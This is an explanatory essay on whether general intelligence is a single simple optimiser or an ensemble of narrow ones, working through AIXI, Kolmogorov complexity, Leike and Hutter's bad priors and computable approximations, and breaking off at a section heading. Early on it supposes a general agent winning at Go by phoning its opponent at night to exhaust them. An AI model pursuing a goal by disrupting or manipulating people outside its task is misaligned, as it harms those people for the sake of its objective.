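# Whether General Intelligence Is One Simple Optimiser or an Ensemble of Narrow Ones

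## What does it mean for general intelligence to be one simple optimiser or many narrow ones?

General intelligence is the ability to do well at many kinds of problem, including unfamiliar kinds. Humans have it to some degree. The same person can learn to play chess, plan a round of deliveries and pick a friend's face out of a crowd. Researchers in artificial intelligence have disagreed for decades about what produces this breadth. Some think that one general procedure handles every kind of problem, and that chess positions and faces are just different inputs to it. Others think that the breadth comes from many procedures, each good at its own kind of problem, plus some way of choosing among them, combining them or making new ones.

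In this debate, an optimiser is a process that searches for options that score well on some objective. A chess program searches for moves that lead to a win, and a route planner searches for an order of stops that keeps the trip short. A domain is a class of problems that share enough structure for one method to work on them. Narrow optimisers work efficiently in one or a few domains and poorly elsewhere. The usual example is Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. It couldn't even play checkers, as *Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?* points out in the online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

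In October 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on the risks of advanced AI, proposed that "intelligence" should mean efficient cross-domain optimisation. His longer account, *General intelligence*, illustrates "cross-domain" with animals. Bees build hives and beavers build dams by instinct, while a human can look at both and imagine a huge dam with a honeycomb structure inside. Cross-domain optimisation also includes making plans that involve several domains. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, could consider only legal moves. A more general agent with the same goal might learn that humans play badly when tired, learn how telephones work, and phone its opponent in the middle of the night.

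The word "efficient" matters just as much, because without some such condition the definition would include random guessing, which finds the best of any finite set of options if it runs for long enough. *Seq Rerun Efficient Cross-Domain Optimization* summarises the idea as, in effect, a system's optimisation power divided by the resources it needs, or by the optimisation that went into building it. Finding a name in an alphabetical list of a million takes half a million checks on average when going through the entries in order, and about twenty when halving the list at each step.

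### Two hypotheses

In 2022, DragonGod, a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, expressed doubt that anything simple could satisfy Yudkowsky's definition, first in a short comment and then in a longer post, *Is General Intelligence “Compact”?*. By "compact", DragonGod mostly meant "non-composite". General intelligence would be compact if an optimiser could handle real-world problems in general without being made up of distinct narrow optimisers.

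The post contrasts two views. Its Compact General Intelligence Hypothesis, or single-optimiser hypothesis, holds that there are non-composite procedures that optimise efficiently across the domains that turn up in the real world. Progress in AI would then consist of finding better ones. DragonGod also offers looser versions, in which the procedure might work on most important problems, or on common ones, or work better in domains that are more likely to come up. None of them requires success at everything, which is sensible because anyone can construct problems that defeat every general agent. *General intelligence* gives the example of recovering a long random string from its cryptographic hash, a fingerprint that is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. A trivial program that already contains the string will "solve" the puzzle, but no general reasoner that fits in the physical universe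 will.

According to the Ensemble General Intelligence Hypothesis, efficient optimisation across domains always comes from "gluing together many narrow optimisers", and non-composite procedures are hopelessly inefficient, not universal in the way that matters, or nonexistent.

DragonGod describes the glue, the step that chooses the optimisers, as a mathematical function. Its input is a handful of example problems from a domain, and its output is one or more narrow optimisers from the set of all possible ones, perhaps with a rule for combining their results. The matching needn't be one to one. If a solver must play chess, route deliveries and recognise faces, a single tree-search routine might serve both chess and routing, while faces might take two optimisers, one to find the face in a photograph and another to match it to a name. DragonGod describes this step as selection because that is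 easier to reason about, but expects that in practice the solver would generate optimisers, such as a face matcher built after seeing some faces, rather than carry a catalogue of every possible one.

How to combine the specialists is the least worked-out part. Suppose the solver must hand each parcel to a named person. The best route then depends on how long to search a crowded lobby for a face before driving on, which neither the router nor the face matcher can work out alone. An earlier LessWrong post, *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* (2014), granted that networking specialists might produce a good generalist, but questioned whether very different intelligences can be networked at all. A commenter noted that good algorithms exist for pooling several predictors. The reply was that those predictors all answer the same question. Someone planning an expedition like Columbus's has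 to divide their time between seeking royal funding and inspecting ships, and a vote among experts on royalty and experts on ships can't determine the best split.

DragonGod calls the whole argument "exploratory and unconfident" and the two pictures an oversimplification. Reality might lie between them, though DragonGod expects it to be much closer to one than the other. DragonGod leans towards the ensemble mostly because the human brain has specialised circuitry, but concedes that evolution may have produced this design even though another was possible.

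Both hypotheses also depend on how "domain" is defined. If a domain is a class of problems on which one method works, then a method that works on everything makes everything one domain. The single-optimiser hypothesis then becomes the claim that the real world is a single domain or a few. The post presents this as a harmless rewording, which it is if people fix the list of domains before asking how many of them one method can handle. They could base that list on what the problems look like or on what earlier methods could do. If they instead redraw the boundaries after each success, they can make either hypothesis true.

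### A process that makes specialists

The most useful reply to the post came from a reader who objected that two categories were too few. The reader distinguished three imaginable agents:

- a "simple" agent, which applies one process to every task and needs no internal adaptation;
- a "universally adaptable" agent, which needs special-purpose processes but can make them as tasks arrive;
- an "ensemble specialized" agent, which has special-purpose processes and limited ability to go beyond them.

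DragonGod answered that "ensemble" had mostly meant the universally adaptable agent, and that a fixed team of specialists had never been a candidate because the world contains too many kinds of problem for any fixed team to cover. Such a team is close to what people ordinarily call narrow AI, which *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) describes as systems that perform a fixed set of tasks in a narrow domain. The idea of an agent that makes its own specialists had also come up in 2014, when a commenter on *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* guessed that the nearest thing to a general intelligence module might be a "skill acquisition module", which is not very clever itself but can produce modules that are.

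One consequence of this clarification is that finding specialised machinery inside a mind no longer settles the dispute. A solver that learns chess by growing a chess module will contain one, and so will a solver that was built with one. They differ in how they handle a new task, such as reading X-rays.

A bigger problem for the sceptic is that the process that makes the specialists is itself an optimiser. It searches among methods for those that score well on a new domain. If it does this efficiently for many domains, it meets Yudkowsky's definition by itself. If it also has no distinct parts for different domains, then one non-composite process produces all the specialists, and a believer in the single optimiser can claim to have been right about that process, if not about the specialists. DragonGod accepts that a procedure for generating procedures is still a procedure, but doubts that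 it is a simple one. The dispute therefore depends largely on whether the process uses one learning rule to build both chess players and face matchers, or separate tools for each.

The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* notes that a variant of AlphaGo's algorithm went on to break records in chess and that the same algorithm did well at Atari video games. It takes this as evidence that generality comes in degrees. The learning algorithm stayed much the same from game to game, but each game got its own trained network. Whether this counts as one general method or many specialists therefore depends on whether we mean the algorithm or the networks it trained.

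The reader and DragonGod also disagreed about what happens when such an agent improves. The post had said that under the ensemble hypothesis, getting better at prediction in one domain need not help in others. The reader objected that a better maker should help in every domain for which it makes something. DragonGod answered that a better maker mostly helps the agent learn new domains faster, and does little for accuracy in domains it has already mastered. That seems right for an agent that keeps its old specialists. An agent that can easily rebuild its specialists would improve in every domain, and from outside it would look much like a single optimiser that had improved.

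The same middle position appears, unnamed, in a more public dispute. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, argue that human intelligence isn't general at all. They say Magnus Carlsen is good at chess only compared with other humans, who are bad at it, and that people feel general because they can't perceive their own blind spots. They report that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk replied that this argument confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, and that a brain can learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that a brain with finite time and memory can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

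Hassabis's reply assumes a system is "given enough time," so it leaves out the efficiency that Yudkowsky's definition requires. The critics want the field to aim for adaptability, measured by how fast a system learns new tasks, so they aren't defending a fixed set of specialists. Both camps describe something that learns, but neither says whether the learner is one process or several.

### Four meanings of "simple"

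DragonGod was unsure whether to call the non-composite property "compact" or "simple", and recognised that "simple" had another technical meaning. Calling a general intelligence simple could mean at least four things: that it has a short description, that it has no distinct parts for different domains, that it needs little computation, or that it contains little learned content (knowledge picked up from examples or experience). An argument that establishes one of these is often wrongly taken to establish another.

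Description length is the sense with a proper theory. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object, as Grünwald and Vitányi (2008) explain in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints the object and then halts:

K(x) = the smallest length of p, over all programs p that print x and halt.

A string of a million zeros has a tiny complexity, because the sixteen-character Python program `print("0"*10**6)` produces it. At eight bits a character, that is 128 bits. If a coin is tossed a million times and the results are written as 0 for tails and 1 for heads, almost certainly no program much shorter than a million bits will print the sequence. There are 2^1,000,000 possible sequences but fewer than 2^999,980 programs shorter than 999,980 bits, and each program prints at most one sequence. So fewer than one sequence in 2^20, or about one in a million, has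 a program that saves more than twenty bits. The first million binary digits of π look like coin tosses but have low complexity, because a short program computes them.

The number depends on the computer, or equivalently on the programming language. Grünwald and Vitányi show that this dependence is limited. If a Java program prints some string, a LISP program can print it too, by containing a translator from Java to LISP followed by the Java program. The LISP version is longer by at most the length of the translator, which is the same for every string. The argument also works in the other direction, so the two complexities never differ by more than a constant.

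The constant hardly matters for very long strings, but a proposed recipe for general intelligence is one particular object that may be quite short, in which case the constant can outweigh everything else. *Two-Dimensional Kolmogorov Complexity and Validation of the Coding Theorem Method by Compressibility* (2012) warns that in practice it can be arbitrarily large. *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* (2008) describes how to manipulate the result by designing a language in which a very short program stands for a long and messy string. With enough such substitutions, even a row of zeros can come out as more complex than any other string. One could likewise design a language in which a single symbol means "the chess, routing and faces solver", however long that solver is. Nobody would choose such a language in good faith, but an algorithm is always short relative to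 some language, and there is no exact measure of its length that is independent of language.

Finding a short program for general intelligence would prove that one exists, but years of failing to find one would prove very little, because no program can compute the Kolmogorov complexity of every string. Kolmogorov complexity also ignores running time, so two programs of the same length count the same even if one finishes in a second and the other takes billions of years.

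Having no distinct parts is harder to define, because a mind can have parts in more than one way. Yudkowsky (2002), in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, criticised the search for a single essence of intelligence as "physics envy" and described the mind as a supersystem of many specialised subsystems. So Yudkowsky, whose definition DragonGod borrowed, did not favour the single-optimiser view, at least then. But many of his subsystems specialise by internal function. He points out that the heart supplies oxygen to the body whatever the body is doing, rather than serving only one activity, such as running down prey. *General intelligence* makes a similar suggestion about skills. Smithing and spear-fighting look unrelated, yet both need real-time motor control with error correction, and one part of the brain may supply that to both. A mind whose memory, planner and visual system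 all take part in every task has many parts, but it isn't composite in the sense at issue here, which requires distinct parts to do the work in different domains.

Five ways to build the three-job solver show how much the senses differ. The first solver tries every line of play, every order of stops and every face-matching program up to some length, and keeps whichever scores best. The second stores millions of solved examples and copies the answer from the one closest to the new problem. The third, which an ordinary engineer would build, uses a switch to send each problem to a chess engine, a route planner or a face matcher. The fourth, which a modern laboratory would build, is one neural network trained on all three jobs. The fifth is a short program that searches through other programs, keeps whichever scores best on each job, and sends new problems to the winner for that job.

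| Solver | Short description? | No parts for separate domains? | Little computation? | Little learned content? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Try every candidate | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Copy the nearest stored example | No | Yes | Fairly little | No |
| Three specialists behind a switch | No | No | Yes | Only the face matcher needs much |
| One trained network | Training program yes, data no | Unknown without looking inside | Heavy to train, light to use | No |
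| Search for the best program per job | Yes | No | No | Little at the start, more as it finds winners |

A solver that tries every possibility is simple, but it is too slow to meet the efficiency requirement in Yudkowsky's definition of intelligence. A van with 20 stops can visit them in about 2.4 quintillion orders. A machine that checks a billion orders a second would need 77 years to check them all, and about 490 million years for 25 stops.

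People are misled most often by the case of the trained network. Andrej Karpathy's *microgpt*, a single short Python file from 2026, trains and runs a small GPT-type language model without outside libraries. A note at the top calls the file the complete algorithm and adds, "Everything else is just efficiency." That is a fair remark about description length, but efficiency is half of what the argument is about, and "everything else" in a commercial model includes enormous amounts of computation and billions of learned numbers. We also can't tell from the file's brevity whether the trained network has separate machinery for separate domains.

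A system can also have a lot of learned content but a short description. Imagine a chess network that trains only by playing against itself. It ends up with millions of learned numbers, but the rules of chess, the training program and the random seed are enough to regenerate them all, so the shortest description of the finished network is small. Computation turns that short description into a knowledgeable player. Much of the player's knowledge will be of no use elsewhere. The reader who proposed the three kinds of agent observed that anyone who gets good at chess learns about particular configurations of pieces, and that this knowledge won't carry over even to Go, whether the learner is one general process or a collection of specialists.

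The program that searches for other programs is closest to DragonGod's suspicion. It might take only ten lines to write, but it uses a chess program to solve a chess problem and a different program to process a photograph. DragonGod likewise claims that AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical definition of an ideal agent, is composite even though its Kolmogorov complexity might appear low.

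## Is AIXI simple if its definition fits on one line?

Marcus Hutter introduced AIXI in 2000 as a definition of the best possible agent when computation is unlimited. This one formula seems to define an agent that can learn to play chess, plan delivery routes and recognise faces. If it does, the ensemble hypothesis looks false. In each cycle, the agent takes an action and receives a percept, which consists of an observation and a reward, a number that measures how well it is doing. Its goal is to collect as much reward as possible. It starts with no information about its environment, and the theory assumes only that some program could generate that environment.

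Veness, Ng and colleagues (2010), in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, give the action at step t as:

aₜ = arg max(aₜ) Σ(oₜrₜ) … max(aₜ₊ₘ) Σ(oₜ₊ₘrₜ₊ₘ) [rₜ + … + rₜ₊ₘ] Σ(q) 2^(−ℓ(q))

Here a, o and r are actions, observations and rewards, m is the number of steps the agent looks ahead, and ℓ(q) is the length of program q in bits. The last sum is over every program q that prints exactly the percepts o₁r₁ … oₜ₊ₘrₜ₊ₘ when a fixed universal computer U runs it on the actions a₁ … aₜ₊ₘ.

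### Planning and learning

The alternating max and Σ signs describe the agent's planning, which is called expectimax. Each max picks the best action, and each Σ averages over the percepts that might follow it. Because the later max signs sit inside the earlier Σ signs, the agent can base its later actions on what it has seen by then.

Suppose a courier has one parcel, two equally likely addresses and time for a single drive. A successful delivery earns 10 points, so driving straight to either address earns 5 on average. Phoning first loses 1 point but reveals the right address, so the courier can then earn 10, for a total of 9. Expectimax therefore picks the phone call, although the formula has no separate reward for curiosity. Information is valuable to AIXI whenever it leads to more reward later.

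This half of the formula alone requires a lot of computation. With four possible actions and eight possible percepts, each step has 32 combinations, so looking ten steps ahead means working through 32^10 sequences, about a quadrillion.

The agent learns through the last sum, in which each program is a possible environment that takes in actions and prints percepts. A program drops out if it would have printed something different from what the agent has seen. Each remaining program q keeps its weight of 2^(−ℓ(q)), so each extra bit of length halves the weight. This adds actions to Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964 for predicting sequences.

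The formula as written uses deterministic programs. Veness and colleagues also give a version for environments that involve chance, where each environment ρ starts with weight 2^(−K(ρ)) and K is Kolmogorov complexity. After each percept, the agent multiplies each environment's weight by the probability it had assigned to that percept, then rescales the weights to sum to one, which gives the posterior weights.

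For example, two environments of 10 and 30 bits start with weights of 2^(−10) and 2^(−30), so the odds favour the shorter one by 2^20 to 1, or about a million to one. Suppose the 10-bit environment treats each observation as a fair coin toss, while the 30-bit one contains a rule that predicts each observation with certainty. Each correct prediction then doubles the odds in favour of the longer environment. After 20 correct predictions the two have equal weight, and after 30 the odds favour the longer one by about a thousand to one. If the rule fails even once, the longer environment's weight falls to zero permanently.

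A theorem limits how long this learning can take. Let μ be the true environment, and suppose it is computable. At each step, take the difference between the true probability of each possible percept and the probability that AIXI's mixture gives it, square these differences and add them up. The expected total over all steps, however many there are, satisfies:

total expected squared error ≤ K(μ) ln 2

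The true environment μ is one of the terms in the mixture, with weight 2^(−K(μ)), so the mixture always gives a history at least 2^(−K(μ)) times its true probability. The natural logarithm of the ratio of the true probability to the mixture's is therefore at most K(μ) ln 2, however long the history. This logarithm is a sum of one term per step, and each term's expected value is at least the expected squared error at that step. The total expected squared error is therefore also at most K(μ) ln 2.

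For a 100-bit environment the ceiling is 100 × 0.693, or about 69. A prediction that is completely confident and completely wrong has a squared error of 2, so the agent can expect to make at most about 35 of those in total. Over a million steps, its average squared error is below 0.00007. But 100 bits is very little, since even the Python program that prints a million zeros takes 128. If the shortest program for some realistic environment had a billion bits, the ceiling would be 693 million, too high to be a useful guarantee within a human lifetime.

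The theorem also covers only prediction. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report co-authored by Hutter, specifies the sense in which AIXI acts optimally. AIXI earns the highest average reward over all computable environments, when the average uses the same weights that AIXI starts with. It does not earn the highest possible reward in every environment.

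### Is the sum an ensemble?

DragonGod claims only in passing, in *Is General Intelligence “Compact”?*, that AIXI is composite, but the claim is easy to argue from the formula. The formula sums over all programs, so it includes every computable specialist, such as one that simulates a chessboard and an opponent, one that simulates the traffic of a particular city, and one that produces photographs of a particular crowd. AIXI never invents a method for a new domain, because the method was there from the beginning with a small weight. It learns by moving weight towards the programs that have predicted well. This closely resembles the glue in DragonGod's ensemble, which picks specialists after seeing some examples.

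We can also write the predictor mathematically as a committee. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, shows that a mixture is the same thing as an aggregator, which takes a weighted average of the probabilities given by a pool of predictors. The aggregator never does much worse than the best predictor in its pool, even when we don't know in advance which one that is. Suppose the penalty for each prediction is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened, so that a probability of one half adds one bit. If a specialist in the pool starts with a weight of 2^(−30), the aggregator's total penalty will never exceed the specialist's by more than 30 bits on any sequence.

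But most members of this committee are predictors, not optimisers. The chess program in the sum contains the rules and an opponent, and it predicts the board after a move. Expectimax looks for good moves, and it does so in the same way for chess, parcels and faces. So AIXI has two parts, a planner and a predictor, and because both work in every domain, they don't make it composite in the sense at issue. The division between them isn't fixed, though. Genewein and colleagues report recent work showing that the predictor could in principle take over most of the planner's work, and Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, describe relatives of AIXI that predict their own actions along with their percepts. In agents like these, the components being mixed come closer to being complete players.

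AIXI has a single history, and a program keeps its weight only if it accounts for all of that history, so AIXI does not pick a chess specialist for chess and a face specialist for faces. If the agent plays chess in the morning and delivers parcels in the afternoon, a program that simulates only chess is ruled out once the deliveries begin. The remaining programs model the whole world, including chess and parcels. Whether such a program has separate parts for separate domains depends on the world. The favoured program may have no such parts if the shortest account of the agent's experience is a few general laws from which both boards and streets follow, but it will have many if that account is a list of unrelated rules. AIXI would settle on a different specialist for each domain only if someone ran a fresh copy in each.

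Some of the programs in the sum are themselves good general predictors, so not all of them are narrow. In the version that allows chance, the mixture over all environments even belongs to the class of environments it averages, provided a program can approximate its weights from below (Leike and Hutter, 2015, *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*).

The composite reading of AIXI is hardest to reconcile with a two-line proposition in Veness and colleagues, which states that a mixture of environment models is itself an environment model. The only condition on an environment model is that, whatever action the agent takes next, the probabilities of all the ways a history could continue add up to the probability of the history so far. If every model in a collection meets this condition, so does their weighted average, because summing the probabilities and then averaging gives the same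 result as averaging and then summing.

For example, suppose a committee has two experts with equal weight, one certain that a coin always lands heads and the other certain that it always lands tails. Before the first toss, the committee gives heads a probability of one half. If the coin lands heads, the second expert loses all its weight, and the committee predicts heads from then on. A single expert could make the same predictions in every case by following the rule that the first toss is equally likely to land heads or tails and every later toss repeats it. An observer therefore couldn't tell from the predictions whether one expert or two had made them.

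Sterkenburg describes a theorem that extends this to all of Solomonoff induction. One can write each of its predictors either as a weighted mixture over a list of models or as a single universal machine that reads random coin tosses as its program. In the second form, the probability of a sequence is the chance that the machine prints it. Both forms cover exactly the same set of predictors, so the committee and the single machine are two descriptions of the same mathematical object.

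DragonGod's claim, then, can apply only to procedures for computing AIXI. AIXI itself is a function from histories to actions, so it has no parts, though a particular way of computing it could. If someone could run the formula literally, program by program, the machine would contain every possible specialist and could fairly be called composite, but other ways of getting the same answers need not be. DragonGod has a stronger case for refusing to count AIXI as evidence for the single optimiser. That hypothesis requires a procedure that is efficient across real domains, whereas AIXI gets its breadth by including every program, which takes unlimited computation. For the same reason, AIXI isn't evidence for the ensemble either.

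### A short definition without a program

Kolmogorov complexity measures the length of programs, and no program computes AIXI, so DragonGod's concession that AIXI's Kolmogorov complexity "might appear to be low" also needs care.

An argument that goes back to the philosopher Hilary Putnam shows that the difficulty already arises for the predictor. Given any program that predicts the next bit of a sequence, a second program can run it on the bits so far and output whichever bit it rates no more likely than the other. The resulting sequence is computable, but the predictor never learns it, because it never gives the correct next bit a probability above one half. So every computable predictor fails on some computable sequence. Since Solomonoff's predictor succeeds on every computable sequence, it cannot be computable.

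A task can have a short definition even if no program can do it. "Given any program, report whether it ever stops" fits on one line, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this. Both this line and AIXI's formula are short because they state what the answer must be and leave out how to find it.

Approximation is a weak defence of the low figure. Veness and colleagues call AIXI "asymptotically computable", meaning that a short program can keep producing better guesses about the formula's value. The guesses eventually settle, but nobody can tell from them when they have. An agent has to act at some point, so it needs a rule for when to stop and use the current guess. Sterkenburg observes that any computable rule of this kind turns the procedure into an ordinary computable predictor, to which Putnam's argument applies. The computable agents derived from AIXI, such as AIXItl and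 MC-AIXI, are different agents with their own description lengths and failings.

### The choice of machine

The one-line definition also doesn't specify which universal computer U to use, and the length of every program depends on that choice. This is tolerable for pure prediction. *Realism about the external world* (2026) reports that theorists usually treat the choice as largely insignificant, because the probabilities that two universal machines give to any sequence differ by at most a constant factor, and that they rely only on results that hold for every machine. The error bound still holds in this sense, since changing U shifts it by at most a constant.

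Leike and Hutter show that nothing comparable holds for an agent that acts. They construct universal machines that make AIXI behave badly. The simplest applies to an agent with a fixed lifetime of m steps. The first m bits of every program form a mask, and each bit determines whether the machine flips one of the agent's actions before passing it to the rest of the program. All masks are the same length, so they have equal weight. Averaged over the masks, every sequence of actions leads to the same prospects. The agent is therefore indifferent between all possible ways of behaving, and even the most foolish counts as optimal.

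Another of Leike and Hutter's constructions, the dogmatic prior, is more disturbing because it is harder to dismiss. It works for any computable way of behaving, such as doing nothing. They add to the normal mixture an environment that is indistinguishable from it as long as the agent does nothing, but gives zero reward forever after the agent does anything else. They call this outcome hell. The hell environment gets a weight of one half and the normal mixture a weight of ε/2, where ε is a small number such as 0.01. As long as the agent does nothing, both make the same predictions, so no observation changes their relative weights, and the agent keeps giving hell a probability of about 99%. If rewards run from 0 to 1, any other action is worth less than 0.01 on average. The agent therefore keeps doing nothing as long as that promises more than 0.01, even if a single different action would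 let it earn nearly 1.

This doesn't contradict the error bound. The bound covers only the percepts that follow the actions the agent actually takes, and the agent predicts those very well. It learns nothing about the actions it avoids. In a game that rewards each correctly guessed bit, a dogmatic AIXI can get only a third of the bits right, which is worse than tossing a coin. Given a row of slot machines, it can stay forever at any one that pays something.

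Legg and Hutter proposed measuring intelligence by average reward over all computable environments, with simpler environments counting for more. AIXI gets the top score if the agent and the test measure simplicity with the same universal Turing machine. Leike and Hutter show that if the machines differ, some versions of AIXI score arbitrarily close to the minimum, and that on a suitably chosen test, an agent that does nothing scores almost the maximum. They also show that a weaker standard, that no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one, is worthless because every agent meets it. For any agent, one can construct environments that reward exactly its choices and punish all others.

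Leike and Hutter agree that these machines are unnatural, but excluding them requires a definition of "natural", which is difficult to give. One could require that the chosen machine and some ordinary reference machine each be able to imitate the other with only a short translator. That rules out the machine behind the indifferent agent if the agent's lifetime is long, since this machine needs m extra bits to imitate the ordinary one. The requirement is much less effective against the dogmatic machine, which needs only seven extra bits to imitate the ordinary one when ε is 0.01. The translator in the other direction is also short if the dogma is as simple as "do nothing". Someone also still has to choose the reference machine. Averaging over all the machines doesn't remove the arbitrary choice. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) proves that such averages yield the same class of priors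 as before, so the choice moves from the machine to the weights on the machines.

There are two better repairs, but both change the formula. An agent that looks only one step ahead can't be deterred by hell, so it succeeds at predicting bits, but it can't plan. Adding a separate drive to explore gives an agent that eventually does well whatever the machine, in a weak, long-run average sense. But that agent has to take exploratory actions that it can tell are probably very harmful or dangerous.

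### Whose simplicity?

The weights 2^(−ℓ(q)) are often taken as a mathematical form of Ockham's razor, the preference for simpler explanations. If the world is objectively simple, a single learner that favours simplicity should do well in all of it, as the single-optimiser hypothesis requires. Sterkenburg doubts that the theory supports this. Solomonoff's predictor is guaranteed to learn every computable pattern because it gives each one some positive weight, and any other positive weights would give the same guarantee in the long run. The weights do affect how quickly it learns each pattern, but using a different machine can make the head start for any particular pattern as large or as small as one likes.

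Bennett (2024), in *Is Complexity an Illusion?*, goes further by treating whatever interprets a description, such as a programming language or a piece of hardware, as a vocabulary of basic statements. If the vocabulary includes every possible statement, any behaviour can be described in one statement, so all behaviours are equally simple. Short descriptions can go with good generalisation only because real vocabularies are finite and some process, such as natural selection, has given useful things short forms. Bennett proposes that learners instead prefer "weak" hypotheses, which rule out as little as possible while still fitting the examples. In his earlier experiments, this raised the rate of successful generalisation by 110 to 500 percent compared with choosing the shortest hypothesis. But his proof that weakness is the best guide assumes that all tasks are equally likely, which is as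 much a choice as which machine to use. Program length is also not the only formal candidate for measuring simplicity. *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (2026) also considers the learning coefficient, a quantity from the theory of Bayesian learning that depends on how many nearby settings of a model's parameters fit the data almost equally well.

This shows that AIXI's formula doesn't contain a structure that one learner could exploit in the real world, though the real world may still have one. Whoever picks the universal machine U puts that structure in. A machine with short codes for chessboards, streets and faces would give AIXI a good deal of specialist knowledge before its first observation. Genewein and colleagues accept that the choice may matter in practice, and suggest that the remedy may be to train a predictor on as much interesting data as possible, in which case the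 bias would come from the data. Sterkenburg adds that for any computable prediction method, someone could pick a universal machine and a resource limit that would make the method count as an approximation of Solomonoff's ideal. Knowing that a program approximates AIXI therefore tells us very little unless we also know which environments it considers and how it searches for a plan.

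## What do the computable versions of AIXI do, and how well?

No program computes AIXI, so every working version has to compromise. The mildest compromise is the one described earlier, a program whose guesses eventually settle on the right answer. A function that has such a program is called limit computable. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, argue that an ideal agent must be at least limit computable to guide people who build real agents. They then prove that AIXI, as usually defined, is not limit computable when it plans over an unlimited future.

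Ties cause part of the trouble. If turning left and turning right are worth exactly the same, a program that keeps refining its estimates may put left slightly ahead at one moment and right slightly ahead the next, and go on switching forever. Either action would do, but it is hard to establish that they are tied. The other source of trouble is the usual definition of value, which counts only futures in which the percepts never stop.

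Leike and Hutter avoid both problems by defining value one step at a time and accepting an agent that is ε-optimal, meaning that its action is worth at most ε less than the best one. Such an agent could stay with left unless its estimate for right were ahead by more than ε/2. Because the estimates converge, the agent eventually stops switching, so this version is limit computable. For an agent with a fixed lifetime, they prove that no program computes the exactly optimal action, but they leave open whether that action is limit computable. The ε-optimal version is limit computable in this case too.

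A program can approximate AIXI in a strict sense, but nobody knows how long to wait for a good action. Practical agents approximate it more loosely. Their designers limit the length and running time of the programs the agents consider, replace "all programs" with a smaller class of models, or train a neural network to imitate the ideal predictor.

### AIXItl

Hutter's computable version, AIXItl, considers only programs of up to l bits and runs each for up to t steps per cycle. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2007), Hutter says the best imaginable result would be an agent that computes for t steps and does at least as well as every other agent that computes for t steps, but he doubts that one exists. No such predictor exists, because Putnam's trick of predicting the opposite takes hardly any extra time, as *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) points out.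 So for every computable predictor, there is another of about the same speed that beats it by an unlimited margin on some sequence. Hutter therefore lets AIXItl be much slower than the agents it has to match.

The programs in AIXItl are policies, or complete recipes for acting, whereas the programs in AIXI's sum are possible environments. Each policy takes in the history so far and outputs an action and a number, which is an estimate of the reward the policy will go on to earn. A program could win every comparison by always printing an enormous number. AIXItl therefore admits a program only if there is a proof that its number never exceeds the reward that AIXI's mixture would predict for it. The procedure is as follows:

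1. Write out every string of a certain length, check which ones are valid proofs of this kind, and keep the programs they are about.
2. Discard any program longer than l bits.
3. Run every remaining program on the history for up to t steps. If one doesn't finish, set its estimate to zero.
4. Take the action that comes with the highest estimate, receive the next percept, and return to step 3.

Each cycle takes on the order of t × 2^l steps. If l is 1,000 bits, which is only 125 characters of code, then 2^l is about 10^301, while the observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms. The setup in step 1 takes even more steps, because the number doubles with every extra bit of proof, and a proof about a program is typically much longer than the program.

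Hutter lists other weaknesses of AIXItl. It can miss an excellent policy if the proof of that policy's estimate is too long. Its policies must also be able to continue what other policies have started, which can be awkward.

AIXItl fits DragonGod's description of an ensemble much better than AIXI does. AIXI needs programs that account for its whole history, but AIXItl chooses a policy afresh in every cycle. It can admit a chess program that prints zero whenever there is no chessboard in view, and a delivery program that prints zero whenever there are no parcels. If the agent looks ahead only to the end of the current job, the chess program can win the comparison in the morning and the delivery program in the afternoon. Yet AIXItl can be described very briefly, by some fixed code and three limits (on program length, running time and proof length), and doubling the program length limit l adds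 only about one bit to that description. DragonGod's claim that an agent can be composite despite low Kolmogorov complexity is doubtful for AIXI but can be true of AIXItl.

AIXItl need not behave like an ensemble, though. If some general policy of at most l bits can act well within t steps and has a short enough proof, it may win the comparison in every cycle, and the other programs will then have no effect on AIXItl's actions. The answer depends on whether such a policy exists, which is more or less the question we started with.

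Hutter notes that many AI researchers think intelligence comes from combining enough methods and explicit knowledge in the right way. He disagrees in theory, where computation is unlimited, because AIXI is simple and seems to serve all needs. In practice he agrees that designers should supply special-purpose algorithms from the start to save computation, probably many of them for simplifying the agent's inputs and outputs. Designers could also present these algorithms to the agent as its first observation, but Hutter says it would be cheating to claim that such an agent had no special-purpose algorithms.

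### Planning by sampling

In 2010 Veness and colleagues built MC-AIXI(FAC-CTW), usually shortened to MC-AIXI-CTW, the first version of AIXI that ran at a usable speed. It keeps AIXI's division into planning and learning but needs less computation for both.

For planning, the agent doesn't work through every sequence of actions and percepts. It samples some hundreds or thousands of possible futures from its model of the environment and records the average reward that follows each action. At each point in a simulated future, it tries the action a with the highest score:

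score(a) = average reward after a, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, + C √(log T / Tₐ)

Here T is the number of simulations that have reached this point, Tₐ is the number of those in which the agent then chose a, and C is a constant that sets how much the agent explores. Suppose C is 1 and 100 simulations have reached some point. The agent turned left in 90 of them, with an average reward of 0.6, and right in the other ten, with an average of 0.3. Left scores 0.6 + 0.23 = 0.83, while right scores 0.3 + 0.68 = 0.98, so the agent turns right in the next simulation. This way, the agent doesn't abandon an action for good because of a few unlucky simulations. With enough simulations and a suitable C, the averages converge on the values that a full expectimax search would give.

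### Learning by context tree weighting

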